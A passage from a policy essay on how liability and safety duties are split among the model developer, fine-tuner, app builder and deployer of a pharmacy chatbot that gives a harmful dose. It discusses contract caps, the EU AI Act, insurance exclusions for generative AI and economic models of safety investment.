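Suppose C pays B $1,000 a month, and their contract caps B's liability at 12 months' fees, or $12,000. The customer sues C and wins $200,000. Even if B's fine-tuning was entirely to blame, C can recover only $12,000 from B and has to pay the other $188,000 itself.

The result changes if she sues B, or if C has also promised to indemnify B against claims about its app. The table assumes that B was entirely at fault, that both companies can pay and that C could recover everything from B if the contract didn't prevent it.

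| Contract between B and C | Who bears the loss if she sues C | Who bears the loss if she sues B |
|---|---|---|
| No terms on liability | B: $200,000 | B: $200,000 |
| B's liability to C capped at $12,000 | C: $188,000, B: $12,000 | B: $200,000 |
| The same cap, and C indemnifies B | C: $188,000, B: $12,000 | C: $200,000 |

With both terms in place, C bears nearly all the loss whichever company she sues, even though B caused it. B is unlikely to recover its $12,000 from A if A gave no warranty that its model was accurate.

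C might be able to escape these terms. Courts are often reluctant to make one company pay for another's carelessness unless the contract clearly requires it. Some caps also have exceptions, and OpenAI's does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. If B had known that its model confused adult and child doses and had hidden this, C could use a similar exception to claim the full amount, but C would need B's test results as proof.

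### Why the cap doesn't bind the customer

A contract generally binds only the parties that agree to it. The customer never agreed to the $12,000 cap, so she can collect $200,000 from B if B is legally liable to her. An indemnity gives B a claim against C, but B remains liable to the customer, and the claim is worth little if C is bankrupt.

The same principle can work against her. She usually can't enforce the rule that a pharmacist must review the advice, because the companies made that promise only to each other. But she could use the rule as evidence that they knew unreviewed advice was dangerous.

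D's website may have its own terms, which she may have accepted before using the chatbot. Many countries limit what such terms can do. In the UK, for example, a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. If she had asked on behalf of her father, he would not have agreed to any terms.

### The written agreements that EU law requires

The EU's AI Act will require companies to share some of the information that standard contracts leave out. Article 25(4), in the European Commission's text, requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its models, tools and other components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models.

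This could give C a right to A's or B's test results that it could never have negotiated alone. But the article does not determine who pays for a harm, so a supplier could provide all the required information and still cap its liability at $12,000. Like the rest of Article 25, the requirement won't apply before December 2027.

It is harder to apply to a long chain. If D became the provider by putting its brand on the chatbot, it would need terms covering B's model, even though D may not know that B exists. Under CERRE's proposal to use existing contracts, the information D needs would pass from A to B to C to D, with the most sensitive parts going only to regulators. This is more practical than asking D to sign an agreement with every supplier, but one weak contract could still stop the information from reaching D.

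The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements, free of charge. They would help small companies that can't afford to have lawyers draft their own. In June 2026, CERRE still described such terms as something that could make information sharing common practice. A large supplier could refuse to use them, but it would have to explain to its customers why its own terms offered less.

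### What governments can negotiate

Public bodies can sometimes get terms that a small company can't. Anthropic may adapt its use restrictions for certain government customers if it considers the remaining safeguards adequate. OpenAI has a version of its enterprise agreement for US federal agencies that buy through a central purchasing scheme.

Changes to a contract don't necessarily make the product safer. Google's federal terms give it a "right to intervene to defend" an agency that an outsider sues, whereas OpenAI's 2025 business agreement gave sole control of the defence to the company that provides an indemnity. The difference probably exists because the Justice Department normally represents the government in court. Google still gives federal customers no general warranty that its services are free of errors.

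A government could use its buying power to require version numbers, logs and quick notice of incidents. A developer that had to build these features for a large public contract could then offer them to smaller customers at little extra cost.

### Will insurance cover the rest?

C's insurance may not cover the remaining $188,000. Many American businesses have commercial general liability insurance, which covers injuries to outsiders. But in January 2026, Verisk, a company that writes standard wording for insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation), according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

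The definition of generative AI is broad. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' association Big "I", quotes it as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", which clearly covers the pharmacy's chatbot. C could argue that the outdated leaflet caused the overdose, but the exclusion applies to any injury "arising out of" generative AI, and American courts tend to read those words broadly.

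*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by August there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force, and no insurer offered replacement cover through the ordinary state-regulated market. S&P Global reports that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American asked regulators to let them limit claims involving AI. A Berkley exclusion for professional and directors' liability also applies when a company fails to recognise AI content made by someone else. This could affect deployers like D, which buy their AI from other companies.

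Other insurers may charge more for the risk instead of excluding it. Some in the UK are starting to cover AI explicitly, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) adds that cyber or property insurance may still cover some losses, such as those from business interruption. The head of the insurance broker Marsh warns of "real confusion and uncertainty" in Saini (2026), *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. He has a commercial interest in broad cover, but his concern is reasonable because, as of July, there was no leading court decision on how far the exclusions reach.

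The exclusions also weaken the contracts. If C has neither insurance nor savings, its promise to indemnify B is nearly worthless. The loss would then fall on B, on another company the customer can sue, or on the customer herself.

### Do the terms follow knowledge or bargaining power?

One view is that these contracts give each duty to the company that knows most about it. The rule on human review fits this view well, because D can tell whether a pharmacist has checked an answer and A can't. So do the indemnities for copyright claims, because A knows what data it trained on and C doesn't.

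There is also a reasonable argument for caps. Suppose each year one in a hundred of B's customers causes a $200,000 loss. Without a cap, B would pay an average of $2,000 per customer, a sixth of the $12,000 each one pays. B would have to raise its prices or turn away medical businesses.

But a cap also gives B less reason to prevent the harm. With the cap, B's average cost falls to $120 per customer. For each customer, an extra test that cost $500 and halved the risk would prevent $1,000 of losses but save B only $60. B would have little financial reason to run the test unless it feared losing business or thought victims might sue it directly.

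The other view, that large suppliers use their bargaining power to push risk onto smaller companies, better explains the terms about money. A knows more than anyone about its model's general weaknesses, yet its customers bear most of the cost when someone is injured because of them. If contracts placed risk on the company that knew most about it, we would expect a developer at least to guarantee that it had disclosed the dangerous faults it knew about. Neither Anthropic's commercial terms nor OpenAI's 2025 agreement contains such a guarantee.

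## How should safety duties be divided along the chain?

In the earlier contract example, B had little reason to run a useful test because a liability cap protected it from most of the loss. Removing the cap would not always solve the problem. When several companies share the cost of a harm, a precaution may cost each company more than it saves that company, even if it would save the group money.

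Suppose a wrong dose would cause a loss of $1,000 and has a 10% chance of happening, so the average loss is $100. For $30, A could do extra safety work that halves the chance. This would save $50 on average, so it is worth doing. But if A and C each bear half of any loss, A saves only $25 by spending $30, so it does nothing and the risk stays at 10%. A would do the work only if it bore more than 60% of the loss.

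*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the economist Steven Shavell's analysis of accidents to this problem. Liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply. If several parties can each reduce it, any party with nothing to lose will do too little, and the example shows that a party with something to lose may do too little as well.

### Why the companies can't always bargain their way out

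C would also save $25 if A did the work, so it could pay A to do it. If C paid $15, each company would end up $10 better off. Any payment between $5 and $25 would benefit both, and no regulator would have to decide who should do what.

This works only if the companies bear the full loss between them. If the customer could recover just $400 of her $1,000, the safety work would save A and C a total of $20. They would then have no reason to spend $30 on it, however well they negotiated.

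It also works only if C can tell whether A has done the work. A would gain $10 by taking the payment and doing the work, but $15 by taking the payment and doing nothing. C couldn't learn much from the results, because there would be no overdose 95% of the time with the work and 90% of the time without it. C won't pay if it expects A to cheat.

A could instead agree to bear 70% of any loss, which would give it a reason to do the work even if nobody checked. But suppose C could spend $30 on a better filter that also cuts the chance by five percentage points, so that the two precautions together would remove the risk. C would then need to bear more than 60% of the loss to have a reason to buy the filter, and the two shares can't add up to more than 100%.

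A rule about precautions can lead both companies to take them even when a fixed split of the loss would not. Under one such rule, a company pays the whole loss if it alone skipped its precaution, and the two companies split the loss if both skipped theirs. Whatever C does, A expects to pay $50 if it skips the work, so it spends the $30. C faces the same choice. Someone must decide which precautions were reasonable and check whether each company took them, but a court or regulator can demand records that A would never show C. This is a good economic reason to give each company specific duties as well as a share of the loss.

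### What formal models predict

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyses a game between the developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies agree how to share the revenue, the developer brings the model to some level of safety, and the specialist can then add more. Customers pay more for a safer product. The cost of adding safety rises with the square of the amount added, so two moderate contributions cost less than one large one.

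The table works through the simplest case, with revenue shared equally and every cost and revenue constant set to one.

| Rule | Safety added by developer | Safety added by specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, specialist must reach 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

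A weak safety rule that applies only to the specialist makes the product slightly less safe than no rule. The specialist has to reach 0.49 whatever the developer does, so the developer can stop investing and still collect half the revenue. The specialist then does all the work and keeps almost no profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this kind, some weak rule will make the product less safe however the companies split the revenue, provided each gets a share.

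Rules for both the developer and the specialist double the level of safety and raise both companies' profits. A promise alone wouldn't achieve this, because once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding 0.25 than the 0.5 it had promised. The rules hold the specialist to its promise, which is why companies might sometimes welcome regulation.

The game assumes that everyone can measure safety, that the regulator enforces its rules perfectly, and that injuries to outsiders don't affect anyone's profits. It also assumes that the specialist can't make the product less safe than the developer left it. B's fine-tuning could do that, so the game leaves out one of the main reasons to regulate fine-tuners.

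A newer model, in Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), does not produce the backfiring effect. In it, one developer supplies several competing companies. In the main version, only those companies pay for accidents, but the developer can charge more for a safer model. When the developer does more safety work, its customers do less, but the total does not fall. A minimum standard for either the developer or its customers never lowers total investment in safety, though a very strict one could drive the developer out of the market or lead its customers not to use AI.

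Tsoy attributes the different result to the earlier game's cost assumptions and its simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. Timing probably matters too. In Tsoy's model, the companies negotiate fees after the developer has done its safety work, so the developer can charge for what that work saves them. In the earlier game, they fix the split beforehand, so the developer gets nothing for saving the specialist money. Tsoy's order seems closer to the market for hosted models, where a developer can set a new price for each version. Backfiring is therefore a risk to check for when drafting a weak rule for downstream companies, but not one to expect every time.

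Tsoy still finds that the developer may invest too little, because it recovers only part of what its work is worth to others. Suppose $300 of safety work by the developer would save ten app makers $50 each. If the developer can recover only half of that $500 through higher fees, it earns $250 and does not do the work. The app makers would be willing to pay the missing $50 together, but each negotiates its own fee. A subsidy or a legal minimum for the developer's safety work could solve this.

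This model also has limits. It assumes identical app makers and perfect enforcement, and it covers ordinary errors rather than catastrophes. Its main measure of welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers.

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* covers competition policy instead of safety duties. It examines how much consumers gain beyond the price they pay when one developer sells fine-tuning and computing to two rival companies. Policies that strengthen price competition help consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive. Otherwise, thinner profit margins discourage the rivals from improving their models. Subsidies for computing help consumers only when those costs are low. Policies that strengthen competition over quality always help consumers, although they reduce the rivals' profits and raise the developer's.

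The analysis doesn't show who should prevent an overdose, because it includes neither accidents nor liability. It does suggest that publishing error rates could be useful. If pharmacies could compare how often each chatbot gets a dose wrong, C would have a commercial reason to improve its chatbot. Publishing error rates would protect job applicants much less, because employers, not applicants, choose the software that ranks them.

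### Should the duties fall mainly on model developers?

Williams and colleagues compare three ways to deal with the risks that arise when one company modifies another's model.

| Option | Main advantages | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate the companies that modify models | Regulators can act directly against a dangerous change | There are thousands of such companies, and many know little about the original model |
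| Make model developers guard against dangerous changes | There are few developers, and they have money and expertise | They can't predict every change and may forbid useful ones |
| Add no new rules, but issue guidance or clarify liability law | Regulation stays narrow | Companies may ignore guidance, and victims may struggle to prove their claims |

They recommend that governments use these options in stages, starting with voluntary guidance for everyone. When governments regulate model developers, they should include duties to deal with likely modifications. They should then watch for harm from modified models and regulate some downstream companies if the other measures aren't enough.

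Under such rules, A might have to test whether fine-tuning weakens its model's warnings and tell B which changes are risky. If B used A's fine-tuning service, A could monitor the training, limit how much B trains the model or end B's access. A could also make the original model safer than it needs to be, so that it stays acceptably safe even if fine-tuning weakens it somewhat.

In the pharmacy case, these duties could have prevented part of the harm. A could have discovered that ordinary medical training makes its model more careless about doses, but not that C would tell the model to be brief or give it an outdated leaflet. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026) take a similar view in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*. They argue that leading developers can often see and react to problems fastest, but that other companies can't hand all their duties to them,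 and each layer should answer for its own contribution.

If A publishes its weights and has no further contact with the people who use them, it has to meet almost all of its duties before release. It can fine-tune the model in the ways others are likely to, test it, and publish the results. If the tests show an unacceptable danger, A can withhold the weights.

### Should fine-tuners have their own duties?

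The case for regulating fine-tuners is that they can change a model a great deal for very little money, and a rule that covered only A would miss those changes. Williams and colleagues cite research on techniques that improve models after their original training. Most of the techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

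They would limit the duties to modifications that could raise the risk to an unacceptable level. A fine-tuner that met the conditions for their proposed register would also have to show that its changes had not raised the risk that far, or that it had dealt with the danger, for example by restoring the safeguards or restricting who used the model.

B would probably escape these duties, just as it would escape the register. For everyday harms such as a wrong dose, a duty that depends on what B knows also gives B a reason not to find out. A small duty to compare the model before and after B trains it would be better. B could ask A's model and its own the same questions about doses, and tell C if the answers had become more dangerous.

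This duty would be especially useful for open-weight models, because B chose the changes and can test them even if A doesn't know that B exists. The duty would be hard to enforce against an anonymous hobbyist, but C could refuse to build a medical product on a model without test results.

There is still little evidence that modified models cause much harm. Williams and colleagues call verified examples "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because news reports seldom reveal whether someone had changed the model. This scarcity supports their advice to watch first and regulate widely only if the harm appears, as long as incident reports start to record who modified what.

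### Should duties follow control and foresight?

Teichmann would give more duties to a party that has control over the product, can foresee the danger, profits from the product or has the means to prevent harm. Reed and colleagues use similar criteria (contribution, knowledge, control and the capacity to prevent harm), but would still hold the organisation that uses the AI mainly responsible. Microsoft, which supplies AI services to such organisations, funded their research.

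These principles work well for individual precautions, such as D's pharmacist check, C's filter and A's tests for common errors.

The principles are less helpful when they point to different companies. A may have the most expertise and earn the most money, while C has the most control over the finished chatbot. Neither list includes a rule for deciding which principle should take priority.

Blycha and colleagues suggest a simpler rule for liability, under which each participant answers for failures in the layer it controls. A contract naming C as the owner of the finished system would not by itself make C responsible for layers it can't control. This would stop A from using contracts to shift liability for its own faults down the chain. But in the invented test results, most of the danger came from the interaction between B's training and C's prompt, which doesn't belong to any one layer.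 C should have the duty to look for this danger, because it can test the finished chatbot and delay selling it if the test goes badly.

Teichmann's control principle is also the reason for relaxing some duties on open models. But A had complete control until it published the weights, so it should still have a duty to test for faults that were already there.

A regulator needs a way to influence suppliers, whatever principle it adopts. Reed and colleagues describe a British rule for financial firms that outsource their IT. The firms must ensure that suppliers report developments that could seriously affect the service, cooperate with the regulator and give auditors access. Suppliers responded by offering special contracts for financial firms. A pharmacy regulator could copy this by forbidding pharmacies to use a chatbot unless they receive test results and notice of updates. One small pharmacy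 has little bargaining power over C, but C would lose too much business if it refused every pharmacy in the country.

The UK also has a more direct regime, begun in 2025, under which the Treasury can designate a supplier as critical if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The supplier must assess itself every year and take part in tests and incident exercises. These duties make sense for the supplier of a model that many banks rely on, but would be excessive for most fine-tuners.

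### Should each company have to prove its share?

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) proposes that the companies share liability and that each has to prove why it should pay less. The proposal draws on Superfund, the American law that makes polluters pay to clean up contaminated land. Waste from several companies often mixes underground, so it can be impossible to show whose chemicals did the damage. Courts generally let the government recover the whole cost from any one responsible company, unless that company can show a reasonable basis for dividing the harm.

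Hilbert would set each company's share by how specifically it intended the behaviour that caused the harm and how foreseeable the harm was. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides, whose maker chooses the sides and their weights but not which side lands face up. Similarly, A chose the training that made wrong doses more or less likely, though it did not choose the customer's dose.

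Like joint and several liability, this would spare the pharmacy's customer from having to find out who contributed what. It would also give the companies a strong reason to keep logs and old model versions, because a company without records would have trouble proving that its share was small. This could overcome companies' fear that good records only help the other side in court.

The companies would still argue about the interaction between B's training and C's prompt, since no test can divide it. Hilbert accepts that courts divide shares by a rule rather than by exact probabilities. The choice of rule matters for safety as well as fairness. If a court always gave A and C half the loss each, they would have the same incentives as in the $30 example, and neither would take its precaution. Hilbert's approach partly avoids this, because a company's share depends on what it knew or should have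 known. The court would also need to substantially reduce the share of any company that had taken reasonable care.

Nguyen and colleagues propose a narrower rule that would let the victim collect full damages from any negligent deployer or user of generative AI. They point out that Nevada and Oregon normally limit each defendant to its own share but make exceptions for certain environmental harms. Their experiment suggests that jurors would not find an innocent deployer at fault just to make sure the victim gets paid. The proposal wouldn't settle how A and B should divide the cost, because it treats developer and deployer as one party.

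Full shared liability would be harsh on the publisher of an open model. Suppose 1,000 companies use A's free model and each has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a $200,000 loss. If the other companies had no money, A could expect to pay $200,000 a year for a product that earns it nothing. It might stop publishing models. Hilbert suggests that if an open model comes with adequate warnings, much of the responsibility could pass from its developer to those who deploy and use it. A fair rule would limit A's liability to its own share if it had tested the model properly and disclosed the results, and make it liable for more if it had not.

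Hilbert also mentions funds that pay victims without settling who was at fault. The United States taxes every dose of certain vaccines to compensate people who may have been injured by them. About 60% of the fund's awards come from settlements in which the government doesn't find that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar levy on AI products could pay the pharmacy's customer quickly. But a levy that charged careful and careless companies the same amount would give neither a reason to improve, so it could only supplement other rules.

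### A division for the pharmacy

These proposals can work together if regulators first assign precautions to each company and courts then apply shared liability if harm still occurs. A would test for common errors, disclose what it found and warn customers before changing the model. B would compare its model with A's. C would test the finished chatbot, with its real prompt and leaflets, and would be responsible for the whole product. D would arrange for a pharmacist to check the answers and would keep the filter on. If an overdose still happened, the customer could collect damages from any company that had failed in its duty, and the companies would divide the cost according to what each had neglected.

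If A had published the weights, its tests and warnings would have to come with the release. B, C and D would keep the same duties, because they would still control the same things. Faults discovered after publication would remain a gap, since A might have no way to warn B directly.

### Can small companies comply?

The strongest practical objection to downstream duties is their cost. A test that costs $20,000 adds $2 per customer for a company with 10,000 customers, but $400 for one with 50. Williams and colleagues warn that such costs can keep start-ups out of the market or lead them to ignore the rules. Regulators would also have many more companies to inspect. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 organisations in 2023.

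Governments can reduce the cost of the duty without removing it. A regulator or a pharmacists' association could publish one set of dosing questions for every company to use. B could document only its own changes and rely on A's documents for everything else.

Exempting small companies completely would be a mistake, because a small company's chatbot can recommend a fatal dose as easily as a large one's. The American food rule can exempt the smallest shops because they sell very little of the food. Software doesn't have this limit, since a company with five employees can serve a million people. If regulators want an exemption, they should base it on the number of users and the possible harm, not the number of staff.

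### Can developers foresee enough?

Developers object to upstream duties on the grounds, correctly, that they can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model. *Regulating AI Agents* concludes that companies have to keep refining how they manage an agent's risks once it is in use. A rule that made a developer responsible for every consequence would punish it for choices it knew nothing about.

But A can foresee that people will ask about medicines even if it can't foresee C's chatbot. Anthropic's usage policy requires a qualified person to review advice about doses, so at least one developer has anticipated this kind of harm. A reasonable duty would cover known types of error, such as wrong numbers and missing warnings, and leave the details of each product to the company that builds it.

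### Would heavy upstream duties favour large companies?

Strict duties for developers could also protect the largest ones from competition. A $10 million testing programme is a minor expense for a company like Google but could ruin a new rival. Developers might also forbid fine-tuning because that seems safer than checking it, or keep far more of their customers' data to monitor them. Williams and colleagues warn that this could stifle useful products and give developers more power over the companies that depend on them.

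Regulators could limit the damage by reserving the most expensive duties for the most capable models and requiring developers to give a safety reason when they refuse a modification. Moving all the duties downstream would not necessarily help small companies either. A developer that makes its own app can ask its engineers about the model's faults, while C has to ask a supplier that may also be a competitor. Requiring A to give C the same safety information it gives its own app team would make the chatbot safer and reduce that advantage.
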